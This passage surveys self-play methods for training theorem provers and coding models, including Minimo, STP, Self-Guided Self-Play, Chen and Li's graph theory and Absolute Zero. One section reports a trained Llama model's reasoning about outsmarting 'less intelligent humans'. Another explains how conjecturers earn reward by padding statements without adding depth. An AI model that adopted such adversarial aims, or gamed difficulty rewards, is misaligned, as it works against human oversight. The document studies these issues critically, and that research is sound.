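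In the early rounds, Minimo proves only about 10 to 20% of its conjectures. Expert iteration as Polu and colleagues practised it would discard the failed searches, but Minimo looks through them for other statements it proved by accident. The idea comes from an established reinforcement learning method that treats an attempt that missed its goal as a successful attempt at whatever it did reach.

Suppose the network conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0. The axioms define addition with two rules, where $S(m)$ is the number after $m$:

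$$n+0=n,\qquad n+S(m)=S(n+m).$$

A search could take these steps:

1. Since 1 is $S(0)$, the second rule gives $2+1=S(2+0)$.
2. The first rule gives $2+0=2$.
3. Putting the second equation into the first gives $2+1=S(2)=3$.

The search runs out of budget without proving 2 + 1 = 0, which is false. But the three steps are a complete proof of 2 + 1 = 3, so the program replaces the original goal with 2 + 1 = 3 and records the attempt as a success.

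To find such proofs in a large tree, the program distinguishes forward actions from backward ones. A forward action derives a new fact, like the three steps above. A backward action changes the goal, for example by splitting it into the two cases of a proof by induction. The program starts where a forward action has just proved something and walks back up the tree until it meets a backward action, because the steps above that point belong to a different goal. It then deletes steps that the new proof doesn't need. It keeps only statements it hasn't seen before, since facts such as 0 = 0 would otherwise dominate the training data.

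Relabeling helps both roles. The three steps teach the prover how to add, and the statement 2 + 1 = 3, with its grade, gives the conjecturer an example of a true equation. Without relabeling, the conjecturer would learn only that 2 + 1 = 0 went unproved in this search. A single search can yield hundreds of new true statements.

### What Minimo learned in five rounds

The experiment covered propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, with separate training for each and three random seeds. Each run had five rounds and took 8 to 16 hours on one graphics processor. In all three domains, proofs of the network's own conjectures became longer, not counting those from relabeling.

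| Domain | Average proof length, first round | Average proof length, last round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 steps | 5.00 steps | 4 steps | 9 steps |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 steps | 4.21 steps | 5 steps | 11 steps |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 steps | 3.35 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |

Length is an imperfect sign of progress, partly because Minimo often made its conjectures harder by making them longer and more convoluted. A better sign is that later versions of the network gave proofs of new conjectures higher probabilities than earlier versions did, although the gains shrank in the last rounds.

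When the researchers switched relabeling off, the conjecturer settled on easy statements in all three domains. In arithmetic it often wrote 0 = 0 with a few useless assumptions attached. The share of conjectures that the prover proved rose sharply, which could be mistaken for progress. With relabeling, that share fell in arithmetic after the third round, but the prover kept improving on problems the conjecturer had not written.

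Those outside problems were 35 theorems of propositional logic from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, an online game that introduces people to Lean. Minimo had 2,000 expansions for each problem, twice its training budget, and solved more problems after each stage of training. It proved four of the logic theorems only after the last stage, including the law that if $A$ and $B$ together imply $C$, then $A$ implies that $B$ implies $C$. In arithmetic, only the final version proved that $S(n)+m=S(n+m)$, which takes an induction on $m$. Its proof of the induction step was 12 steps long, compared with 7 in a proof by the researchers.

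This is real learning from scratch, but on a very small scale. The paper's appendix lists 30 logic statements instead of 35, and one of the ten game levels requires only a proof that $xy+z$ equals itself. The researchers also had to choose theorems with short proofs from the axioms, because Minimo can't reuse what it has proved. Every proof starts from the axioms, and without lemmas a proof can be exponentially longer.

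### STP: conjectures that the prover barely proves

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) applies the idea to language models that already write proofs in Lean and Isabelle. One model acts as both conjecturer and prover, depending on the prompt. For Lean, the researchers started with a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and LeanWorkbook, a collection of statements that a program translated from problems in ordinary language. It contains about 89,000 statements after deduplication.

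The preprint, also called *STP* (2025), shows what the conjecturer reads. Its prompt contains a lemma, a statement that the prover has already proved (the seed) and the seed's proof. The prompt marks the seed as an easy theorem and leaves the model to fill in a hard one. In one example the lemma is that squares are never negative, and the seed concerns non-negative numbers with $a+b+c=1$:

$$a^2+b^2+c^2\le \tfrac14+a^3+b^3+c^3.$$

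For positive numbers with the same sum, the model conjectured that

$$\frac{a^3}{ab}+\frac{b^3}{bc}+\frac{c^3}{ca}\ge 1-a^2-b^2-c^2.$$

This inequality holds with a loose bound, since the left side simplifies to $a^2/b+b^2/c+c^2/a$, which is always at least $a+b+c=1$. The result is too weak to publish, but it is a reasonable exercise for a prover that has just learned to prove the seed.

One round of STP runs as follows.

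| Step | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose prompts | Proofs found so far | Combinations of a seed, its proof and a lemma that the proof uses |
| 2. Conjecture | The prompts | New statements, at most as many as there are unproved statements left in the collection |
| 3. Prove | The new statements and the unproved ones | 32 attempted proofs of each |
| 4. Check and select | The attempts | A pass rate for each statement, then one training set for each role |
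| 5. Train | The two training sets | An updated model for the next round |

In step 1, a program limits how often any one lemma can appear, because a few, such as the lemma about squares, would otherwise dominate. It also replaces some lemmas with a trivial statement, which lets the model conjecture in any direction.

Step 4 produces the training signal. Each conjecture $c$ has a measured pass rate $\hat P(c)$, and it can train the conjecturer only if

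$$0<\hat P(c)\le\tfrac14,$$

which means between one and eight successes in 32 attempts. At least one accepted proof must also use the lemma from the prompt. This keeps the model from ignoring the lemma and writing about its favorite topic.

The conjectures that pass go through a filter for elegance, which compares the shortest accepted proof with the statement:

$$E(c)=\frac{\text{length of the shortest accepted proof of }c}{\text{length of }c}.$$

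STP scores each conjecture by dividing the length of its proof by the length of its statement, then removes the lowest-scoring fifth. A 200-character statement with a 60-character proof scores 0.3 and is likely to be removed, while an 80-character statement with a 240-character proof scores 3 and is likely to stay. The filter is meant to discourage statements that are hard only because their goals are complicated.

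Finally, STP re-weights the surviving conjectures toward the unproved statements in the human-collected set. It divides the total weight equally among the unproved statements and assigns each share to the conjecture most similar to that statement, as measured by the model's internal representations. Suppose five conjectures survive, four about inequalities and one about number theory, and the unproved statements are six inequalities and four problems in number theory. If each statement matches a conjecture on its own topic, the one about number theory gets a weight of 4/10 × 5 = 2, and the four inequalities share the remaining 3. The researchers added this step because the conjectures otherwise became less varied after several rounds. In practice, a conjecture receives no more weight once its weight exceeds 3.

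Because of the re-weighting, people's choice of problems still shapes the curriculum that the model writes. In the Lean run, the human-collected set included the validation halves of miniF2F and ProofNet, a benchmark of university-level problems. After 24 rounds, each validation statement counted in the matching 128 times as much as a LeanWorkbook statement. The test halves stayed out of training, but from then on the conjecturer practised on problems that resembled the benchmarks.

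The prover's training rule is looser. The prover learns from accepted proofs of any statement with a pass rate below one half, whether the statement came from the collection or the conjecturer. Proofs count for less when their statement has many accepted proofs, and shorter proofs count for more. The training set holds proofs from the last three rounds. The researchers also periodically retrain the model from its original state on everything found so far, so that it doesn't forget older skills.

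### Four conjectures in one round

Suppose that the conjecturer writes four statements and that the prover makes 32 attempts at each. The numbers are invented.

| Conjecture | Accepted proofs | Pass rate | Trains the conjecturer? | Trains the prover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 32 | 0% | No | No |
| B | 3 of 32 | 9% | Yes, if it passes the other filters | Yes |
| C | 12 of 32 | 38% | No | Yes |
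| D | 27 of 32 | 84% | No | No |

A may be false or just too hard for the prover. D is too easy to be worth more practice. The prover can still learn from C, but the conjecturer shouldn't write more statements like it, since the prover already proves them more than a third of the time. Only B trains both the prover and the conjecturer. The conjecturer trains to produce B when it sees the same prompt again, so its reward for writing a barely provable statement is a training example to imitate.

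After training, the prover might succeed on statements like B in 16 of 32 attempts. Such statements would then train neither role. On statements like A, the prover might go from no successes to one or two, and the conjecturer would begin learning to write those instead.

A sample of 32 gives only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If the true pass rate on A is 1%, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.99^{32}$, or about 28%. Luck therefore partly determines whether a very hard conjecture enters the training set, but this matters little over millions of conjectures.

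### What STP achieved

Over 48 rounds in the Lean run, the model generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, totaling 51.3 billion tokens. Dong and Ma report that it proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.1% for the previous best, from expert iteration. Because that comparison doesn't hold computing fixed, they also ran two versions of expert iteration, one with extra tuning, on roughly the same number of attempts per round. STP did better than both.

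STP scored only 28.5% partly because many LeanWorkbook statements are impossible to prove. The researchers examined 20 randomly chosen unproved statements by hand and found that only 7 were provable. The rest had problems such as a missing assumption in the original text. From this they estimated that a perfect prover would score between 38.7% and 68.5%, so STP had proved roughly two fifths to three quarters of the provable statements.

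The Isabelle run shows why conjectures help. At one point the prover made about 2.5 million attempts at the 79,000 statements it hadn't yet proved, and Isabelle accepted 131 of those attempts, about one in 19,000. Those statements yielded almost no training data for expert iteration. The prover succeeded much more often on the model's conjectures, so it still had new proofs to train on.

On benchmarks, the picture is more mixed. The scores below allow 3,200 attempts per problem.

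| Model | miniF2F test | ProofNet test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.3% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek's own model, after reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 22.0% |
| STP, with LeanWorkbook alone, 24 rounds | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| STP, full run | 65.0% | 23.9% |

STP gained almost 12 points on miniF2F but only about 3 on ProofNet. LeanWorkbook contains many inequalities like those in school competitions, which may explain the difference. On PutnamBench, STP solved 8 of 644 problems, up from a previous best of 6.

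*STP* also measures part of the effect of the conjectures by comparing two final models, one trained on all the proofs from the run and one trained without the proofs of generated conjectures. With 128 attempts per problem, the first scored 61.2% on miniF2F and 19.5% on ProofNet, and the second scored 58.3% and 17.4%. The difference probably understates what the conjectures contributed, because the second model was still trained on LeanWorkbook proofs, many of which the prover had needed the conjectures to find.

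Newer provers have since scored far higher, with complete results reported on miniF2F and PutnamBench. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* attributes the state of the art to elaborate strategies used when proving, with agents that organise the work in several stages. STP instead writes each proof in one go. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to what today's provers can do, but the comparison with expert iteration is still good evidence that a trained conjecturer can keep a prover learning after a fixed set of problems no longer helps it improve.

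### Later versions of the loop

*LeanConjecturer* (2025) started from 40 mathlib files and generated 12,289 conjectures, of which 3,776 were new and could not be proved by aesop, one of Lean's automatic tactics. This filter is cruder than STP's pass rate because it removes conjectures that a standard tactic can prove but doesn't measure how hard the rest are for a particular prover.

*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) addresses Minimo's inability to build on its own results. The system adds each theorem it proves, along with the proof, to the prover's next prompt. Later proofs can cite the theorem as a lemma or copy its method. The prover gets up to 16 tries at each conjecture, receives Lean's error message after each failure, and can stop early if it classifies the statement as unprovable. Because the learning happens in the prompt, the system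 can build on only as many theorems as fit there.

*GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains a problem composer and a solver together in what it describes as an adversarial loop, so that difficulty follows the prover's ability. Under STP's rule, the conjecturer and prover are only partly opposed, because the conjecturer profits when the prover fails often but earns nothing when the prover fails every time, as it would on an impossible statement. If every failure counted in the conjecturer's favour, the best conjecturer would write only impossible statements. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) accordingly describes the two roles as asymmetric but cooperative.

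*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* introduced Self-Guided Self-Play, the most direct successor to STP, in April 2026. The two projects share two researchers. The new system begins with a fixed set of 3,323 problems and tries to solve as many as possible. It gives its conjecturer a problem that the prover has not solved yet and asks for a simpler, related one, whereas STP gives its conjecturer a theorem that the prover has already proved. The prover then makes eight attempts at each problem, old and new.

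A third copy of the model, the Guide, scores each new problem from 0 to 1 for how relevant it is to the unsolved problem and how cleanly it is put. For a new problem $\tilde x$ written for an unsolved problem $x$, the conjecturer's reward is

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}(\tilde x)\times R_{\text{guide}}(x,\tilde x).$$

The first factor is 0 if the prover never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the pass rate. If the four conjectures from the earlier example made up a batch, this factor would be 0 for A and D, about 0.91 for B and about 0.63 for C. Suppose the Guide gives B 0.2, because it has little to do with its target, and gives C 0.9. The rewards are then 0.18 for B and 0.56 for C, so the easier but more relevant conjecture gets the higher reward.

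The system overtook STP after about a million attempted proofs. Its developers fitted curves to the results and estimated that, with unlimited computing, it would solve 7% more of the problems than reinforcement learning without a conjecturer. After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the 3,323 problems than a 671-billion-parameter prover from DeepSeek did with four attempts per problem. The comparison is unequal because the smaller model made nearly 500 times as many attempts and was training on those same problems.

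The researchers also tested whether the conjecturer needs training. When they froze it and kept training the prover, the results were better than with no conjecturer but worse than with a trained one. The prover soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen conjecturer could write, and useful new ones became scarce. According to the paper, AlphaProof's test-time training used a frozen Gemini model to write variants, though AlphaProof's supplement leaves this open. If that is right, AlphaProof may have hit the same limit on its hardest problems, although a model as large as Gemini can presumably write a much wider range of variants than a 7-billion-parameter one.

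The prover can also leave the conjecturer without a reward to learn from. In one run, the researchers trained the prover with reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against the average. The prover's attempts became nearly identical, so almost all the pass rates went to 0 or 1 and the conjecturer's reward vanished. The system ended up no better than a prover training alone. The version that worked trained the prover only on accepted proofs of problems it solved at most half the time, which is close to STP's rule. The prover's attempts stayed varied enough to produce pass rates between 0 and 1, and the conjecturer kept learning.

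## Does a self-made curriculum keep yielding harder theorems?

Minimo trained for five rounds and STP for 48. Both provers kept improving, but Minimo's gains were shrinking by the end, and runs of this length can't show whether a conjecturer would go on finding harder theorems. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Thomas Chen and Zhiyuan Li prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of theorems a prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds. How far this result applies to real systems depends on the assumptions, and on whether proving more theorems means proving harder ones.

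### Theorems as a graph

Chen and Li treat each theorem as a node in a graph, a network of points joined by links. Write $\mathrm{succ}(x,f)$ for the chance that the prover $f$ writes an accepted proof of the theorem $x$ in one attempt. Two theorems $x$ and $y$ can have a link only if

$$|\mathrm{succ}(x,f)-\mathrm{succ}(y,f)|\le\tfrac{p}{2}$$

for every prover $f$ in some class, for example all the provers that training could make out of a given language model. The constant $p$ is the success rate at which a prover counts as able to prove a theorem.

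One example comes from group theory. In some groups, every element is a power of a single element $g$. For each exponent $a$, there is a theorem that some power of $g$ equals the element $g^a$, and proving it means finding $a$. The theorem for $a$ is linked to those for $a-1$ and $a+1$, because a prover can divide $g^a$ by $g$, solve the easier theorem for $a-1$ and add 1 to the answer.

Apart from a condition on the graph's shape, the framework needs four assumptions:

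- **Starting stock.** The system begins with a supply of theorems whose proofs it knows, such as primary-school problems.
- **Training.** Given enough samples from any collection of theorems with known proofs, training produces a prover that reaches the success rate $p$ on all but a small fraction $\epsilon$ of that collection.
- **Similar success.** Every link in the graph satisfies the inequality above.
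- **Neighbours.** A program can list all the theorems linked to a given one.

In each round of self-play, the system then trains the prover on the current collection, draws theorems from it and moves from each to a randomly chosen neighbour, with this random move serving as the conjecturer. The system keeps the neighbour if the prover's success rate on it is at least $p/2$, records a proof, and uses the theorems it kept as the next collection. If $p=0.6$, a prover that succeeds 60% of the time on a theorem succeeds at least 30% of the time on each neighbour, so ten attempts at a neighbour yield a proof at least 97% of the time.

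This conjecturer is much simpler than STP's. STP rewards its conjecturer only for statements that the prover proves at most a quarter of the time, whereas this loop keeps only the easy ones. Its conjecturer also works the same way in every round, whatever the prover has learned. Chen and Li name this as a limitation and add that their conjecturer can't combine two theorems, for instance by deriving "X implies Z" from "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z".

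### Which graphs give exponential growth

The remaining assumption is that the graph is infinite, that each theorem has finitely many links, and that the graph is well connected. For a conjecturer that picks every neighbour with equal probability, well connected means that there is a constant $\kappa$ such that every finite set of theorems $A$ satisfies

$$\kappa\,|\partial A|\ \ge\ \deg(A).$$

Here $\deg(A)$ is the sum of the number of links at each theorem in $A$, and $|\partial A|$ is the number of links from $A$ to theorems outside it. However many theorems the prover already knows, a fixed share of their links must lead to new ones.

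An infinite line does not meet the condition. Each node has two links, so $n$ consecutive nodes have total degree $2n$, but only two links connect them to the rest of the line. The condition would require $2\kappa\ge 2n$ for every $n$, which no constant $\kappa$ satisfies.

A tree in which every node has three neighbours passes the test. A connected set of $n$ nodes has total degree $3n$. Its $n-1$ internal links are each counted twice in that total, which leaves $3n-2(n-1)=n+2$ boundary links. Since $3(n+2)\ge 3n$, the constant $\kappa=3$ works for sets of any size.

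Chen and Li's bound is simplest when every theorem has the same number of links and the system starts with $N_0$ equally likely theorems. With high probability, the number $K_t$ of theorems that the prover can prove after $t$ rounds then satisfies

$$K_t\ \ge\ (1-\epsilon)^2 N_0\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t}.$$

The bound grows only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2\kappa^2)$, which is about 5.6% for the tree. If training fails on 1% of each collection, the bound rises by about 10% per round, and 1,000 starting theorems become at least 109,000 after 50 rounds. If it fails on 5%, the bound rises by only 1.2% per round. The line has no such guarantee, and a hundred random moves on it typically end about ten links from their start.

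In Chen and Li's group-theory example, the theorems form a ring because the exponents eventually repeat. Like a stretch of the line, a stretch of the ring has only two boundary links, so the growth result doesn't apply. The example does show how a theorem graph can satisfy the other assumptions. For real mathematics and real provers, the connectivity condition is a conjecture, and nobody has mapped their theorem graph.

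The training assumption is also stronger than it looks, and much of the unlimited growth comes from it. The number of samples it requires depends on the class of provers but not on the size of the collection, so it implies that a network of fixed size can learn to prove nearly all of a collection that grows exponentially forever.

### More theorems without more ideas

Even if every assumption held, a count of theorems would not measure their depth. For example, twenty unrelated easy facts yield 1,048,575 theorems if any selection of them can be joined with "and", but proving them all requires no more mathematical knowledge than proving the original twenty.

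A conjecturer would also earn its reward by joining facts together. Suppose it joins twenty facts, and the prover proves each one 90% of the time, independently. The prover then proves all twenty in a single attempt $0.9^{20}\approx 12\%$ of the time, which is low enough to count as barely provable under STP's rule. A reward based on difficulty can't distinguish a theorem that needs a new idea from one that only has many parts to get right.

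Something like this happens in practice. Chen and Li took up the matter of variety because Minimo's conjecturer went in for longer and more complicated statements instead of deeper ones, and because STP needed filters against inelegant ones. An invented example from group theory, one of Minimo's domains, shows how easily it can happen. Let $e$ be the neutral element, which leaves every element unchanged when multiplied with it. The identity

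$$\bigl((x\cdot e)\cdot(e\cdot x^{-1})\bigr)\cdot e=e$$

follows by deleting each superfluous $e$ and cancelling $x$ against its inverse. Adding another dozen copies of $e$ makes the proof a dozen steps longer. Each extra step lowers the probability that Minimo's network gives to the whole proof, so Minimo would grade the padded identity as harder.

STP's elegance filter catches this kind of padding when one powerful tactic proves the whole statement. It works less well on facts joined by "and", because each added fact lengthens both the statement and its proof, so the ratio of their lengths hardly changes.

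### When the conjectures lose their variety

A conjecturer can also produce plenty of good exercises that are all of one kind, which machine-learning researchers call mode collapse. *LeanConjecturer* lists this among STP's weaknesses, saying that the conjectures drift towards particular topics even when the seed theorems are varied. STP re-weights towards its human-collected statements to counter this drift.

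Chen and Li represent mode collapse as a graph with dense clusters and few links between them. A conjecturer that starts in one cluster tends to stay there. To measure how well a prover avoids this, they count every theorem within $\tau$ links of one the prover can prove, where $\tau$ is a small whole number, because the prover might be able to reduce such a theorem, in $\tau$ steps of reasoning, to one it knows.

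Suppose there are two topics of 100 theorems each, and every theorem is linked to all the others in its topic but to none in the other topic. With $\tau=1$, a prover that can prove six theorems from one topic has a count of 100, while a prover that can prove three from each has a count of 200.

Nobody can compute this count directly for a real prover, so Chen and Li propose a measure of the training collection $D$ that guarantees a large count when it is high:

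$$\mathrm{Div}_\tau(D)=\frac{1}{\sum_x q(x)^2/\pi(x)}.$$

Here $q(x)$ is the probability of ending at theorem $x$ after drawing a theorem from $D$ and making $\tau$ random moves, and $\pi(x)$ is proportional to the number of links at $x$. If all theorems have the same number of links, the measure is proportional to $1/\sum_x q(x)^2$, which is roughly the number of theorems that the random moves reach. In the example, the measure doubles when the six training theorems come from both topics.

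Their improved conjecturer chooses neighbours to raise this measure, giving less weight to those from which random moves would lead to the same places. Suppose there are five topics of 1,001 theorems each, and every theorem is linked to the other 1,000 in its topic and to one counterpart in each of the other four. Only 4 of a theorem's 1,004 links lead to another topic, so a conjecturer that picks neighbours at random changes topic about once in 251 rounds. The improved conjecturer in effect treats the 1,000 neighbours in the same topic as a single option, because they all lead to nearly the same theorems. It therefore weights the five topics about equally and changes topic about 80% of the time.

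Chen and Li prove this advantage only over random choice and only for graphs of this regular kind, so their proof doesn't show that their conjecturer would beat a trained one such as STP's. The measure also rewards only breadth, so a collection of trivial facts from every branch of mathematics would score well if random moves from them reached many different theorems.

### Multiplying problems without training a conjecturer

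Several projects get large numbers of new problems from a general-purpose language model or a fixed program. They test how far one can go without a conjecturer that learns.

| | LeanConjecturer | EvolProver | Pythagoras-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 40 mathlib files | 70,000 statements from public collections | About 800,000 statements with verified proofs |
| Result | 12,289 statements, of which 3,776 pass every check | 39,200 statements with verified proofs | About 2 million training examples, including earlier verified proofs |
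| Where the proofs come from | No proof needed to pass | Two existing provers, with 50 attempts per statement | The model's own single attempt |
| Main check on new material | Lean can read the statement, and standard tools can't prove it | Lean accepts the proof | The proof refers to the right statement |

*LeanConjecturer* gives OpenAI's o3 language model a library file and asks for similar but not identical theorems, "as many as possible". A program adds the imports and definitions that the statements need. Lean could read 10,950 of the 12,289 results. Lean's `exact?` command, which looks for an existing theorem that settles a statement at once, eliminated all but 4,130 of these, and the tactic aesop then proved another 354. About three in ten of the original statements remained, and some of those may be false, since neither tool can prove a false statement.

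The system feeds its new statements back into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. For 25 of the 40 files, it was still finding new statements when it reached the limit. A file containing a single theorem about commutators led to 412 statements, 108 of which were valid and non-trivial. So the system can often keep producing new statements for many rounds, but nothing in the loop pushes it toward harder ones. In the second round, it is prompted for theorems similar to those from the first.

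*EvolProver* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to transfer a statement's logical structure to another field of mathematics and to make statements easier or harder. It also uses a program to replace parts of a statement with logical equivalents, for example by reordering the assumptions. Moving statements between fields counteracts the loss of variety. In a sample of 200 seed statements, algebra dominated and calculus was missing, while the altered set was more balanced.

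With 32 attempts per problem, their 7-billion-parameter prover solved 53.9% of FormalMATH-Lite, a benchmark of 425 problems, while a control model trained only on the original public data solved 44.7%. On the miniF2F test problems, the scores were 69.8% and about 52%. The program that rewrites statements accounted for 1.5 to 2 points of the gain on each benchmark, although it adds no mathematics. This suggests that a prover trained on too few phrasings does worse on new ones. Much stronger provers, one with 671 billion parameters, supplied proofs for the new statements, which may explain some of the remaining gain.

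*Pythagoras-Prover* writes five variants of each statement in its verified corpus: a simpler version, a more general one, a useful lemma, a step of the proof and a rewording. The model then writes one proof of each variant and trains on it without checking it in Lean. Lean accepted 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000 of these proofs. The order of training, from easy to medium to hard, is fixed in advance.

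One part of this project does respond to failure. When an existing prover could not prove a statement, the researchers sorted Lean's error messages into seven types and asked language models for simpler problems aimed at each error. They obtained verified proofs for 79.2% of the simpler problems, compared with 28.1% of the original ones. A fixed instruction to simplify failed problems therefore produced provable problems without training the conjecturer. However, the failures came from the prover that wrote the training data, not from the model later trained on it.

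### Does adapting the problems beat simply adding more?

Comparisons so far mostly test training with new problems against training without them. STP beat expert iteration on a fixed collection of problems with roughly the same number of attempts, and EvolProver beat a copy of itself trained without the altered statements. Neither result shows that the problems have to be adjusted as the prover improves. Testing that would require training two copies of a prover with the same amount of computing, one on problems chosen for its current ability and the other on problems from a generator that never changes.

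Published scores are weak evidence about whether a trained conjecturer is necessary. EvolProver scores 53.9% on FormalMATH-Lite and STP scores 48.6%, but Tian and colleagues copied STP's score from earlier work and included STP's published data among EvolProver's seed statements, so their method builds on what STP's conjecturer produced. They also chose reinforcement-learning problems that their model solved sometimes but less than half the time, which is a simple form of adaptation.

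Self-Guided Self-Play comes closest to answering this question. Its prover improved more with a trained conjecturer than with a frozen one. This result supports adapting the choice of what to prove, but only for one 7-billion-parameter model on one set of problems.

Another experiment changes the benchmark as the agents improve. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built agents that rewrite their own theorem-proving code. The underlying DeepSeek language model stays the same, and Lean checks every proof in a part of the system that the agents can't alter. The first agent makes a single attempt at each problem. In each generation, up to three altered agents join the population, and the one with the best score becomes the champion.

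The agents compete on 76 problems at three levels: one-tactic warm-up lemmas, miniF2F validation problems and Putnam problems. After each generation a program updates this set as follows:

1. If the champion has solved no more than 30% of the problems, leave the set alone.
2. Otherwise, remove up to six problems that every agent in the generation solved.
3. Replace each with an unused problem of the same level, or of the next level if the champion solves at least 70% of the current one. New problems count as unsolved, which slows further promotion.
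4. Run the champion on the new set, and use the change in its score to estimate how much harder the set has become.

In step 4, if the champion solved 40% of the old set and solves 32% of the new one, the difficulty coefficient rises by a factor of 40/32 = 1.25. The coefficient went from 1.00 to 3.17 over 15 generations, which probably overstates the increase in difficulty. The champion is the agent with the highest score, and part of that score may be luck. If that luck doesn't repeat on the new set, the coefficient rises even if the new problems are no harder.

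Li and colleagues compared this with a run of the same length in which the 76 problems never changed. They tested selected agents from both runs on the 244 miniF2F test problems.

| Agent | Share of test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 12.7% |
| Best agent tested from the run with fixed problems | 32.0% |
| Agent from generation 2, changing problems | 38.9% |
| Agent from generation 9, changing problems | 11.9% |
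| Agent from generation 15, changing problems | 45.1% |

The changing set did better by 13 points, and Li and colleagues argue that the fixed set stopped pushing the agents to improve once they had mastered part of it. However, about half of the gap was already there in generation 2, when the program could have replaced at most twelve of the 76 problems. A lucky early rewrite would explain that part of the gap equally well. The researchers ran each setup once and tested nine agents from the changing run but only two from the fixed one, which gave the changing run more chances of a high score. The generation-9 agent did worse than the starting agent, so success on the current problems did not reliably predict success on others.

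Harder problems did not lead the agents to more ambitious proof methods either. The successful agents wrote a complete proof, read Lean's errors and tried again, with better tools for checking whether a lemma existed. A few agents tried to plan a proof as a series of lemmas, but they often failed to fit the lemmas together, and only finished proofs counted toward the score.

The curriculum in this experiment adjusted itself, but people had collected all 365 problems in the pool, and only 11 at the middle level were unused at the start. Li and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of agents that propose harder formal problems themselves.

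## What changes when no proof checker stands behind the self-made problems?

The provers in the previous sections can practise on problems they make up because a proof assistant rejects every faulty solution. Other projects run the same loop with a weaker judge, and their results show how much the loop's success depends on the verifier. The table lists four judges, from strongest to weakest.

| Judge | What a "yes" establishes | What can still be wrong |
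|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The statement follows from the axioms and the library | The statement may be a mistranslation or not worth proving |
| Running the code | The program gives this output for this input | The program may not do what its author intended |
| Majority of the model's own answers | The model gives this answer most often | The model may keep making the same mistake |
| A language model's opinion | The answer looks right to the judge | Wrong answers can look right |

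### Absolute Zero: programs in place of theorems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models on programming tasks that the models wrote themselves. One model both proposes and solves, as in STP. Every task comes from a program, an input and the output that the program gives for it, with one of the three hidden:

- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
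- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program give a certain output.
- **Induction:** write the program, given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs. Further pairs, which the solver doesn't see, test the result.

For a program that squares a number, the deduction task might ask for the output on 3, and the abduction task might ask for an input that gives 9. Both 3 and −3 are correct abduction answers, because Python runs the program on the solver's answer and checks that the output is 9.

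For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python computes the output. The task counts as valid if the program runs without an error, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output on two runs. The loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate on a task, the proposer earns

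$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }\bar r=0\text{ or }\bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A task earns a reward of 0.875 if the solver gets it right once in eight attempts, and zero if the solver always or never gets it right. Self-Guided Self-Play uses nearly the same formula for its conjecturer.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family practised only on programs, yet its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. Its overall average was 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best rival of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. But that rival started from Qwen's general model. When Zhao and colleagues also started from the general model, their model averaged 46.8%, so the lead depended on the starting model.

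Training the proposer added only 1.4 points. The general model scored 39.8% before any training, 45.4% when only the solver role was trained, and 46.8% when both roles were trained. The proposer's prompt included past tasks as examples to differ from, and removing them lowered the score by 3 points.

### A worrying passage of reasoning

Zhao and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. In one passage of its reasoning, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment", report several such cases and conclude that the method still needs oversight.

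The passage shows that a model trained this way can produce such text, but not that choosing its own tasks was the cause. Testing that would require counting similar passages before and after training, and in the same model trained on human problems. The passage also doesn't show that the model had a lasting aim. A proposer gets more reward for tasks that the solver usually fails, so talk of outsmarting others would be unsurprising if the model was writing a task at the time.

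Training could make such passages more common. The reward depends on the final answer, but training strengthens all the text that led to it, including any strange remarks. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that repeated rounds could amplify risky reasoning for this reason. The mechanism is plausible, but the warning is not based on a measurement. A proof checker would not remove the risk, because it checks only the formal proof, not what the model wrote beforehand.

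### What running the code cannot check

Running a program in Python shows what the program does, which may differ from what it should do. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, tested this by teaching a 4-billion-parameter model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote tasks in ordinary language and programs to compute the answers. For a task asking how many numbers in the list 3, 5, 7 are at most 5, it would write a program that counts the numbers below 5. Python runs this program correctly and returns 1, so the answer key contains the model's mistake.

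After three rounds of training on such keys, the model gave the right answer at most 3% of the time on questions that exposed the misreading. When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs for the keys, the figure was between 23% and 58%.

Running the code did correct mistakes about how Python behaves. Python rounds 54.5 to 54, but the original model rounded up in such cases, as people usually do, 61% of the time. Training on real outputs reduced the rate of this mistake, and of a similar one about division, to between 4% and 19%.

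Lean also rejects faulty proofs but can't detect when a conjecture misstates what was intended. In Lean, subtracting 3 from the natural number 2 gives 0, so proofs that treat the result as −1 will fail until the prover learns the convention. But if a conjecturer uses natural numbers where it should have used integers, Lean will accept valid proofs of the wrong statement.

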